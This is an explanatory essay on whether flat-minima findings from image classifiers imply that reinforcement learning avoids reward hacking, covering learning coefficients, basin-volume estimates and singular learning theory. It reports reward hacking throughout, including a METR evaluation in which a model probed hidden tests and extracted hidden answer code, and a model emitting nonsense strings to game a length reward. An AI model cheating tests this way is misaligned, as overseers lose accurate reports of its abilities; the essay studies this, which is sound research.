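# Does the evidence on flat minima in classifiers carry over to reinforcement learning and reward hacking?

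## What are flat minima and reward hacking, and what is being inferred from one about the other?

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights at which the network performs well and still does so when the weights change slightly. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in reinforcement learning without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The two ideas come from separate lines of research. Work on flat minima deals mostly with image classifiers and similar networks, which learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. It has found that networks in flat regions tend to do better on new examples than networks in sharp ones. Reward hacking is studied in systems that act, receive a score for their actions, and learn to score higher.

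Some people argue that if training tends to end in flat regions, and bad solutions sit in sharp ones, then training should avoid most reward hacks. The training method itself would then provide some protection against reward hacking. Judging this argument requires definitions, because "flat" and "bad" each have more than one meaning.

### Flatness, basins and volume

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per weight. The loss measures how badly the network at a given point does on its training data. Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape over parameter space, with training as a walk downhill. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the downhill direction from a small random batch of examples, takes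 a short step, and repeats with another batch.

Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights move a small distance from a given point, and a point is flat if the loss rises slowly. The basin around a minimum is the connected region where the loss stays close to its value at the minimum. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, trace interest in such regions to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who defined a flat minimum as a large region of weight settings that all give a similar small error.

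For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², so the best setting is w = 0. If any loss below a small tolerance e counts as good enough, the good-enough settings form an interval of width 2e^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has width 2e^(1/4).

| Tolerance e | Width for loss w² | Width for loss w⁴ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
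| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 100 |

Both intervals shrink as the tolerance tightens, but the one for w⁴ shrinks much more slowly. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients (LLCs) of the two minima. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within e of the bottom shrinks like e raised to the power λ, with an extra logarithmic factor at some minima, and λ is the LLC. A lower LLC means more volume at small e. Halving an already small tolerance means it takes about λ more bits to pin down the good weights.

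With more weights, low coefficients arise when the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics from which the LLC comes, gives a simple example in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near a minimum is a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten weights, the LLC is half of ten, or 5. If only eight of the weights appear in the sum, the other two are free to change without affecting the loss, so the minimum is a two-dimensional plane rather than a point, and the LLC is 4. Murfet calls this freedom degeneracy.

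The LLC differs from curvature, the second derivative of the loss, which is another common measure of sharpness. The loss 100w² has a hundred times the curvature of w², and its interval is ten times narrower at every tolerance, yet both have an LLC of 1/2. Curvature also depends on the units of the weights. Substituting w = 10u turns w² into 100u², which has a sharper minimum, although the network computes exactly what it did before. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC does not change under any smooth, reversible change of variables. However, the LLC describes only the limit of very small tolerances. The loss 10,000w⁴ has a lower LLC than w², but its interval is narrower at any tolerance above 0.0001. Real training stops at some finite loss, so it isn't obvious that the limit is the right case to consider.

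Scherlis and Belrose measure size directly. Their local volume is the share of a reference distribution over weights, such as the one used to initialise training, that falls in the basin around a network where its behaviour stays almost the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they used a strict limit: a neighbouring network's outputs could differ from the original's by at most 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The share was about one in 10^360,000,000. Numbers this extreme arise because small differences multiply across dimensions. If one basin were 1% wider than another in each of 31 million directions, its volume would be larger by a factor of roughly 10^134,000. If training is biased towards larger basins, the bias could therefore be very strong.

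Scherlis and Belrose argue for the volume hypothesis, named by Chiang and colleagues (2022), which holds that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions fill more of parameter space and training picks among low-loss points in a way that is sensitive to volume. In its strongest form, the hypothesis treats training as a random draw from a Bayesian posterior, in which only the loss and the starting distribution matter. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more reasonable to hold that the chance of ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, whatever happens inside it. In the AXRP interview, Murfet similarly says that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD is a guess that can be tested in experiments but that nobody has justified rigorously.

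### Policies, returns and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the network that chooses actions, without labelled examples to fit. For a robot, the actions might be movements. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which responds to a prompt by sampling from its own probabilities. A reward function scores what the policy does, and the return is the expected total reward. Training adjusts the weights to raise the return, so good solutions are high points in the return rather than low points in the loss. Sharpness is then how quickly the return falls when the weights change, and a basin is a region of weights with nearly the same high return.

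The basic training step is the policy-gradient update. For a prompt x, the policy samples a response y, the reward function gives it a reward R, and the weights change as follows:

new weights = old weights + η × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gave to the response, and the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. The baseline b is a typical reward, such as the average over several responses to the same prompt, and η is a small step size. The update makes a response more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Averaged over many samples, these steps move the parameters in the direction that increases the return fastest. The update takes into account how large the reward is but not how the response earned it. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues,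 2025) names PPO and GRPO as the two predominant methods for language models. Both build on this update. PPO limits how much each step can change the policy, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards of a group of other responses.

Rewards for language models come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a second network to predict which response people would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's outputs move further from those of a reference model. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing a final number with the known solution.

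The proxy reward is the quantity that training optimises, and it stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers wanted raised. Reward hacking means raising the proxy through behaviour that lowers the true reward or leaves it unchanged. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1 in true reward, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic gives a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. The proxy therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable whenever such a pair of policies exists. They prove that, if all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions can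 be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

So hackable rewards are nearly universal, at least on this strict definition. The proof shows that a bad pair of policies exists, but it deliberately leaves out how training moves between policies, so it doesn't show that training will find the bad one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy has left its true reward below that of some base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. A policy can therefore cheat now and then without counting as reward hacking, provided it does better overall than the base policy.

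An exploit policy scores by reward hacking, and an intended policy scores by doing the task as meant. The reward gap is the proxy return of the exploit policy minus that of the intended one. In the cleaning example, a robot that does all three rooms earns a proxy return of 1, the same as the robot that stops after the attic. The reward gap is therefore zero, and the proxy doesn't favor either policy. Something else has to determine which one training reaches, and the geometry of parameter space is a natural candidate. When the exploit policy has the higher proxy return, the proxy itself favors the exploit.

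A recent evaluation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example of cheating that can raise a model's score. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, June 2026) reports more cheating by this OpenAI model than by any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (confidence interval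 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

The episode shows how much a proxy can differ from what it stands for in a current model. It is less direct evidence about training, because METR observed the model during tests, and the post doesn't establish which training rewards, if any, taught it to cheat. METR also thinks that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation didn't examine where the model sits in parameter space, so it is evidence that exploits occur and earn high scores, but not evidence about whether they are sharp.

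### From flat minima to reward hacking

Set out in steps, the inference from classifiers to reward hacking runs like this:

1. Training tends to end in flat or large-volume regions of parameter space.
2. Bad solutions are sharp, or occupy little volume.
3. Exploit policies are bad solutions in that sense.
4. So training tends to avoid exploit policies.

People have mostly argued this way informally. In one online discussion of how reinforcement learning selects policies, a commenter objected to the idea that training simply finds whatever scores best. The commenter argued that gradient descent ends at the bottom of large basins, so if two policies earn equally good reward but a slightly less competent version of one does terribly, training is less likely to produce that one. Another participant added that a policy with very high reward may be unreachable if all its neighbours score badly,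 because no path would lead to it. Both arguments rest on intuition, not measurement. The first also depends on an easily overlooked condition, that the two policies earn equally good reward (a reward gap of zero).

Qiu and colleagues make a closely related argument in a published paper. They fine-tuned language models with evolution strategies, a method that adds random noise to the weights, scores each perturbed network, and moves the weights towards the perturbations that scored well. This raises the average reward of neighbouring networks. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers and compared training with evolution strategies to training with GRPO. When the KL penalty was off or very small, the model trained with GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsensical symbols. The model trained with evolution strategies did not, even without a KL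 penalty. Their explanation restates premise 3. They argue that a hacked solution usually lacks good solutions around it, so a method that optimises the average reward of neighbouring networks has trouble converging on it.

The experiment is suggestive, but it isn't enough to establish that explanation. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that GRPO has more chances to find a hacking token because it samples at every token, which has nothing to do with basin width. They say that direct evidence is still missing for their broader hypothesis that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward landscape. The experiment also compares two training methods, one of which, evolution strategies, averages over neighbours by design. An older paper, *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), found that in a simulated walking task, policy-gradient training produced networks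 that were significantly less robust to changes in their weights than those produced by evolution strategies. If that holds generally, then even if evolution strategies tend to avoid sharp exploits, that would be poor evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning does too.

One reader of the work on evolution strategies, who had offered the wide-basin intuition, later questioned it with an example in which one of a thousand perturbed networks lands on a hack worth 100 and the rest earn 1. Qiu and colleagues rescale rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives the hack a score of about 32 and each of the others about −0.03. The next step then goes almost entirely towards the hack, so a narrow basin protects against a hack only as long as the search never lands in it.

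Another reader questioned why all reward hacks should share a geometric property such as fragility under small changes to the weights. The reader argued that people label behaviour as reward hacking based on what they wanted, and that this distinction is not part of the reward function. The reader suggested measuring how reward falls as the weights move away from hacked solutions, and comparing this with other points in weight space.

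Each premise needs different evidence. Premise 1 rests on ideas about SGD on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own examples, and the randomness in each step comes from sampled actions. Many researchers think minibatch noise favours flat regions, but evidence from classifiers doesn't settle whether policy-gradient noise does too. It is also unclear which landscape to measure. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the LLC to policies by replacing loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible return.

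The main support for premise 2 comes from experiments on classifiers, where "bad" means doing well on the training examples and poorly on new ones. An exploit policy need not be bad in this sense, because it can collect its proxy reward as reliably in new situations as in training. Assessing premise 2 therefore requires establishing which kind of failure those experiments studied, and then whether flatter policies also behave better in reinforcement learning.

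The argument therefore depends on premise 3, and testing it means checking whether reward-hacking policies sit at sharper optima than intended ones. Some theory supports the premise. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a connection between the flatness of an optimum and the accuracy of the proxy reward there. But direct measurements comparing the two kinds of policy are very rare.

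Step 4 depends on the other three steps being true and on whether flatness can outweigh a higher return, because a pull towards flat regions competes with the pull of the reward. Singular learning theory has a formula for this tradeoff. The size of the reward gap therefore matters a great deal, and it can be large. For example, when a model cannot solve a coding problem honestly, an honest attempt fails the tests and earns nothing, while a program that reads out the hidden answers earns full marks.

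## What did the experiments on classifiers show, and about which kind of failure?

In the classifier experiments behind premise 2, a bad network is one with a large generalisation gap, meaning that its error rate is much higher on new examples than on training examples from the same source.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 case for flat minima rested on description length. At a flat minimum, rounding each weight to a few digits barely changes the loss, so the network can be described with fewer digits than at a sharp one. Under the minimum description length principle, a model that fits the data should generalise better if its description is shorter. They also wrote a training algorithm that searched for flat minima. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), this algorithm could produce the smallest generalisation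 gap on problems with two classes.

### Large batches, poisoned training and SAM

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues renewed interest in the idea with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), which compared networks trained with small and large batches. Practitioners already knew that large batches tended to give worse test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks five times each with small batches of 256 examples and five times each with large batches of 10% of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they let each weight w change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1), searched within those limits for the highest loss, and divided the rise in loss by one plus the original loss. The table gives the results for four of the networks, with sharpness as a percentage.

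| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

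Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. Across all six networks, the large-batch minima were about 9 to 220 times sharper than the small-batch ones. However, sharpness was a poor predictor of how much test accuracy fell. On MNIST, the large-batch minimum was about 170 times sharper, but test accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points lower. The sharp minima were steep in only about 5% of directions and fairly flat in the rest.

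Keskar and colleagues thought the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins. But a large-batch run also makes fewer updates per pass through the data. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later experiments in which the accuracy gap came from having fewer updates and disappeared when researchers adjusted the number. The title of *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) suggests the same remedy. So the batch-size experiments show that sharpness and poor generalisation occur together, but it isn't clear that one causes the other.

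Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, ran a more direct test by building bad minima on purpose. They added a second term to the loss, which pushes the network towards wrong answers on a separate "poison" set of images from the same distribution:

poisoned loss = (1 − β) × average of −log p over training images + β × average of −log(1 − p) over poison images

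Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and β is the share of poison images in each batch. A large enough network can drive both terms to zero. It then fits the training set perfectly but still fails on new images.

Huang and colleagues trained two networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, using the same architecture, starting weights and settings except for β. Both reached 100% training accuracy. The normal network scored 97.1% on test images, while the poisoned one scored 28.2% and sat in a much sharper minimum. They then measured how far the weights could move in each of 3,000 random directions before the loss reached 0.1, and converted these distances into volumes. The basins around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

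On a small two-class problem, Huang and colleagues started the poisoned training from points along the path of an ordinary SGD run and found a bad minimum near every point, though the ordinary run had ended in none of them. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network with 13 different optimisers, two of which don't use gradients, and every resulting network generalised far better than a linear model with a similar number of parameters. They took this as evidence that the landscape matters more than the choice of optimiser.

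The proposed explanation is that the poisoned network's boundary between classes runs very close to the training points, so a small change in the weights puts some of them on the wrong side. The normal network's boundary is farther from the points.

In one experiment, they arranged red and blue points in rings so that a circle separated the two colours, then narrowed the gap between the inner rings until the circle had to pass very close to many points. SGD stopped finding the circle and instead found contorted boundaries that picked out individual red points and stayed well away from the more numerous blue ones. The bias towards flat solutions therefore worked against the solution people would want. If an intended policy needs finely tuned weights and a reward hack doesn't, the same bias would favour the reward hack.

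In 2021 Foret and colleagues turned the preference for flatness into a training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM lowers the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + δ) over all changes δ of length at most ρ

SAM improves test accuracy on a range of image tasks, and many researchers count this as evidence that flat minima generalize better. That inference holds only if SAM improves accuracy by finding flatter minima, and later measurements have put that in doubt.

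### The rescaling problem

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that common measures of flatness can give very different values for two networks that compute the same function. Their argument uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number a also multiplies its output by a. So multiplying all the weights in one layer by a and dividing all the weights in the next layer by a leaves the network's output the same for every input.

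The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = w₂ × max(0, w₁x). Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is the squared error. For positive w₁ the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², so every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, and all these pairs compute the same function. The largest curvature at such a point is 2(w₁² + w₂²). Starting from w₁ = w₂ = 1 and rescaling by a gives:

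| a | w₁ | w₂ | Largest curvature | Loss after lowering w₂ by 0.01 | Loss after lowering w₂ by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |

By choosing a, one can make the curvature as large as one likes without changing any prediction. The problem with volume is that it can be infinite. The weights with loss below a tolerance e form an endless strip of width 2e^(1/2)/w₁ around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The strip's area out to w₁ = W grows like the logarithm of W, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs has infinite volume in this sense, provided that neither layer's weights are all zero. By this measure all such minima are equally flat, so volume can't be used to distinguish good minima from bad ones.

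This shows that the claim "exploit policies are sharper than intended ones" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure sharpness. It doesn't show that training ever ends at the badly scaled points, and it doesn't explain away the pattern that Keskar and Huang found.

One fix, shown in the last column of the table, is to move each weight in proportion to its size, which makes all three networks respond identically. Measures of this kind are called adaptive sharpness. Huang and colleagues used a related correction, rescaling parts of the network to a standard size before comparing them. Keskar and colleagues' box, which is wider for larger weights, solves only part of the problem.

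### Does sharpness predict generalisation across many networks?

Keskar varied only the batch size, and Huang only the amount of poison. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven settings, including learning rate, depth, width and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Three values of each gave 2,187 combinations. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for each combination, stopped each at the same training loss, and checked how well more than 40 measures ranked the networks by generalisation gap.

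Each ranking was scored with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Measures based on sharpness did best overall. One of them, based on how large a change the network tolerates relative to the size of its weights, scored 0.484, so it put roughly 74% of pairs in the right order. A measure based on the overall size of the weights scored 0.073, and one based on a well-known theoretical bound scored −0.537. The sharpness measure's score varied widely, from 0.762 among networks that differed only in learning rate to 0.148 among those that differed only in dropout.

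This is probably the best evidence in favour of flatness, but it has not carried over well to newer networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) cite a criticism by Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) that Jiang's protocol can hide cases where a measure fails. Their own tests used adaptive sharpness, so Dinh's rescaling could not affect the results, and concentrated on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative.

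The experiments also covered models trained on one dataset and then further trained on another, including BERT, an early language model. Overall, sharpness correlated with training choices such as the learning rate, and these were associated with better generalisation in some settings and worse in others. In several cases, the sharper models consistently made fewer errors on test data that differed from the training data. Language-model policies are transformers that have had further training, so these results seem more relevant to them than the results for small convolutional networks.

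Mason-Williams and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier with and without three standard aids to generalisation: weight decay (a penalty on large weights), data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and SAM. They measured sharpness in ways that layer-by-layer rescaling doesn't affect. The networks trained with these aids often ended up in sharper minima than those trained without them, but they generalised better and were more robust to corrupted images. This was true even of SAM, which is designed to find flat minima.

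The pattern also depended on which networks one compared. Flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps among those trained without any of the aids, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM. A correlation within one group can therefore vanish or reverse when the groups are pooled.

In a simpler experiment, they moved two classes of points closer together, so the boundary between them had to be more exact. Sharpness rose even when the network classified every new point correctly. They conclude that sharpness reflects how precise the learned function has to be, and that precision can come from memorising or from solving a task that demands it. This fits the result from Huang's rings, where the desired solution was also the more exact one.

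### Does volume do better?

Part of the appeal of flatness is that flat regions are large, so it is worth asking whether direct estimates of volume give a clearer answer. The estimator of Scherlis and Belrose builds on the one that Huang and colleagues used. It works as follows:

1. Take the trained network as the anchor, and choose a cost and a cutoff. In the loss-based variant, the cost is the average loss on labelled examples, so the neighbourhood contains nearby networks that do the task about as well. The KL-based variant, which produced the estimate for Pythia 31M, uses the average KL divergence from the anchor's outputs instead, so it needs no labels.
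2. Pick a random direction in parameter space, and use a binary search to find the distance r at which the cost reaches the cutoff.
3. Repeat this for many directions, typically 100. Raise each r to the power n, where n is the number of weights, take the average, and multiply it by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.
4. Choose directions that favour the flatter axes, and apply a correction so that this choice doesn't bias the average.
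5. Measure the neighbourhood by its share of the starting distribution, because ordinary volume can be infinite, for example when some weights connect to pixels that are blank in every image.

Step 4 is there because random directions rarely line up with the long axes of a neighbourhood. Suppose a network has a million weights, and its neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with radius 1 along half of the axes and radius 100 along the other half. The ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But almost every random direction has large components along the short axes, so it reaches the edge at a distance of about 1.4. Using a ball of that radius to estimate the volume would give a result too small by a factor of about 10^850,000.

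Scherlis and Belrose find the flatter axes using a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which the Adam optimiser already stores. This raises the estimates a great deal. The estimator very rarely overshoots by much, since the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m. A higher estimate is therefore a better one, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

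All their experiments used the KL-based variant. They trained two networks with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with Huang's poisoning. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the adjustment in step 4. They could see the difference without using the poison images, and even on clean training images, where the two networks' behaviour was indistinguishable. They hope such estimates might one day help detect hidden unwanted behaviour, but they haven't tested this.

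Earlier in training, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the run. Its volume fell below the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also separated sharply from its performance on the poison set. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison at first just slowed learning. Local volume tends to shrink as a network learns more, so a large volume can mean that a network has learned little, and is not by itself a sign of a good solution.

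Another difficulty with the poisoning experiments is that a poisoned network has to fit extra, wrong labels as well as the training labels, so it satisfies more constraints than the normal network. Those extra constraints might shrink its basin even if the extra labels were correct. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) tested this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* by adding correctly labelled examples instead.

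The experiments compared networks trained on different fractions of a dataset, using the training loss landscape of the smallest fraction. On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images reached about 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images, but the less accurate network had the larger basin in the landscape defined by those images. The same ordering appeared on CIFAR-10. So a solution can fill less of parameter space because it has learned more of the patterns that generalize.

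Fan and colleagues also repeated the poisoning experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the poisoned networks nearly always had smaller basin volumes. Wrong labels amounting to about 3% of the training set were enough to make a noticeable difference, and they shrank the basin more than the same number of correct labels did. They suggest that most sharp minima generalise badly, but a few generalise better than any flat one. In their account, training on a small dataset misses those few because their basins are so small. More data shrinks the basins of the poor solutions faster, until the good ones are the largest left.

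Another of their experiments used modular arithmetic, a task on which networks often fit the training data long before they do well on new examples. As training continued, the basin shrank steadily and test accuracy eventually rose. Earlier work on this task suggests that the final network uses a simple algorithm, so a solution to this task can be simple without being flat.

Fan and colleagues found that SAM led to larger basins and modestly better accuracy, which seems to conflict with what Mason-Williams and colleagues found. The two groups used different measures and different networks, so they could both be right. But if SAM's effect on flatness depends on the measure, then better performance with SAM isn't strong evidence that flatness caused the improvement.

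The experiments support a fairly narrow version of premise 2. Huang, Scherlis and Belrose, and Fan all found that when two networks fit the same training set and one has also memorised wrong labels, the memorising network usually has the smaller basin. The general claim that bad solutions are sharp and good ones are flat has too many exceptions to rely on.

### The generalisation gap and the proxy–true gap

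Even the narrow version concerns a different failure from reward hacking. The classifier experiments use one standard of correctness for training and test images alike, whereas in reward hacking the rule used for scoring is itself wrong. The two gaps are:

generalisation gap = score on training examples − score on new examples, under the same scoring rule

proxy–true gap = proxy return − true return, on the same prompts

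Suppose a language model learns to write programs, and the checker has a flaw: it gives full marks to any program that exits before the tests run. Consider three policies, with invented scores out of 100:

| Policy | Proxy reward, training prompts | Proxy reward, new prompts | True reward, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises answers to the training prompts | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Exits before the tests run | 100 | 100 | 0 |
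| Writes working programs | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The memorising policy has a generalisation gap of 90 and no proxy–true gap on new prompts, while the exploit has no generalisation gap and a proxy–true gap of 100. Scoring the exploit with the same checker on new prompts, as one would test a classifier, would make it appear to generalise perfectly.

The poisoned classifiers resemble the memorising policy. Their training and poison images come from the same distribution, so no simple rule separates the images to get right from the ones to get wrong, and the network has to memorise which are which. That plausibly takes precise weights. Exiting early, by contrast, is a single rule that works on every prompt. There is no obvious reason it would need more precise weights than writing a working program, and it might well need less precise ones.

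Some reward hacks do have a generalisation gap. A policy that memorises the expected outputs of particular training tests will earn no reward when the tests change, so the classifier evidence applies to it fairly directly. RLHF is a mixed case, because the reward network's mistakes on unfamiliar responses are partly an ordinary failure to generalise. But there the classifier evidence would apply to the flatness of the reward network's minimum, and the inference in question is about the policy's minimum.

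This most weakens premise 3, which holds that exploit policies are bad solutions in the sense premise 2 describes. That is false of an exploit that keeps scoring well on new prompts. Even if premise 2 were true of every classifier, it would imply nothing about where such an exploit sits in parameter space. To support the inference, someone would have to show that exploits are sharp for some other reason.

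The classifier comparisons also differ from reward hacking in how strongly the training objective favored one solution over another. Huang's good and bad networks both fit the training set perfectly, so the ordinary training loss barely favored either, and a difference in volume could determine which kind training found. In the programming example, the reward favors the exploit, which earns 100 on the training prompts while the intended policy earns 80.

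## Can flatness outweigh a higher reward?

Flatness only had to break ties in Huang's classifier experiments, but that is not enough when the exploit earns more reward than the intended policy. In the programming example, flatness would have to count for more than 20 points of reward to protect the intended policy.

Singular learning theory, which Elliott and colleagues extended from supervised learning to reinforcement learning, describes how much reward an idealised Bayesian learner gives up for a simpler or flatter solution.

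### The exchange rate between reward and simplicity

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It keeps a probability distribution over all of them, called the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. In supervised learning, a setting gains probability when it predicts the labels well. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so Elliott and colleagues treat regret as a cost and let probability fall exponentially with it:

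posterior probability of w ∝ prior probability of w × exp(−n × estimated regret of w)

Here n is the number of trajectories seen so far. A trajectory is the record of one episode. For a language model answering a single prompt, the trajectory is its response.

Elliott and colleagues have to estimate the regret because the trajectories came from other policies, mostly earlier versions of the one in training. They correct for this by reweighting the trajectories. If a candidate policy would produce a trajectory three times as often as the policy that produced it, that trajectory counts three times in the candidate's average.

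To see how much of the posterior lies near a given policy, one adds up these probabilities over a small region around it. The negative logarithm of the total is the region's free energy, so a lower free energy means more of the posterior. Elliott and colleagues prove that, under conditions discussed below, a region around a local minimum of regret has

free energy ≈ n × regret + LLC × log n

when n is large. The logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out smaller terms.

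The n × regret term in the free energy arises because every point in the region has at least the regret of the minimum, which multiplies its probability by exp(−n × regret). The LLC × log n term arises because only weights whose regret is within about 1/n of the minimum's keep much probability. The LLC is the exponent that sets how fast the volume of those weights shrinks as n grows. That volume is roughly 1/n raised to the LLC, so its negative logarithm is LLC × log n.

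For reward hacking, regret has to mean proxy regret, because training only sees the proxy. The difference in regret between an intended policy and an exploit policy is then the reward gap. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the odds that the posterior assigns to the exploit:

odds of exploit against intended ≈ exp(n × reward gap) / n^D

where D is the exploit's LLC minus the intended policy's LLC.

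In the classifier case the gap is zero and the numerator is 1, so if the exploit has the higher LLC, its odds fall towards zero as data accumulate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes this as the theory's version of the slogan that learning prefers simple solutions: among equally good fits, the one with the lowest LLC gains a growing share of the posterior.

With a positive gap the result is different, because the numerator grows exponentially with n while the denominator grows only as a power of n. The higher reward always wins eventually, and a lower LLC can only delay it. The two sides balance at a critical sample size n*, where

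n* / log n* = D / reward gap

The idea comes from supervised learning. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes posteriors that jump from one region of parameter space to another at a critical sample size. The table applies the formula to invented policies whose rewards range from 0 to 1.

| Reward gap | Exploit's LLC minus intended policy's LLC | Policy with more of the posterior |
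|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | Intended, at every n |
| 0.05 | 300 | Intended until about 67,000 trajectories, then exploit |
| 0.5 | 300 | Intended until about 5,100 trajectories, then exploit |
| 0.05 | −300 | Exploit, at every n |

The odds change abruptly near n*. In the second row, they are about 10^20 to 1 against the exploit at 1,000 trajectories before n* and about 10^20 to 1 in its favour at 1,000 trajectories after it.

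In the last row, the exploit is also the simpler policy, and no term in the formula counts against it. This could well be typical of single-rule exploits, such as exiting before the tests run.

Elliott and colleagues mostly discuss the opposite danger. They treat the policy with the lowest regret as the safe one, and warn that when data are limited, the posterior can concentrate on a simpler, misaligned policy instead. If the reward is hackable, however, the policy with the lowest proxy regret may be the exploit. The same preference for simplicity could then protect against reward hacking, provided the intended policy is simpler than the exploit. They mention reward hacking only as an analogy, in which simplicity creates the flaw in the reward. A reward model trained on human preferences may learn a simple pattern such as "longer responses are better" instead of a complex idea of quality,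 and the policy then exploits that pattern.

### What the formula leaves out

The LLC measures only part of what people mean by flatness. Two basins can have the same LLC but different widths, as w² and 100w² do. Differences in width change the free energy only by a constant, which the formula omits because it doesn't grow with n.

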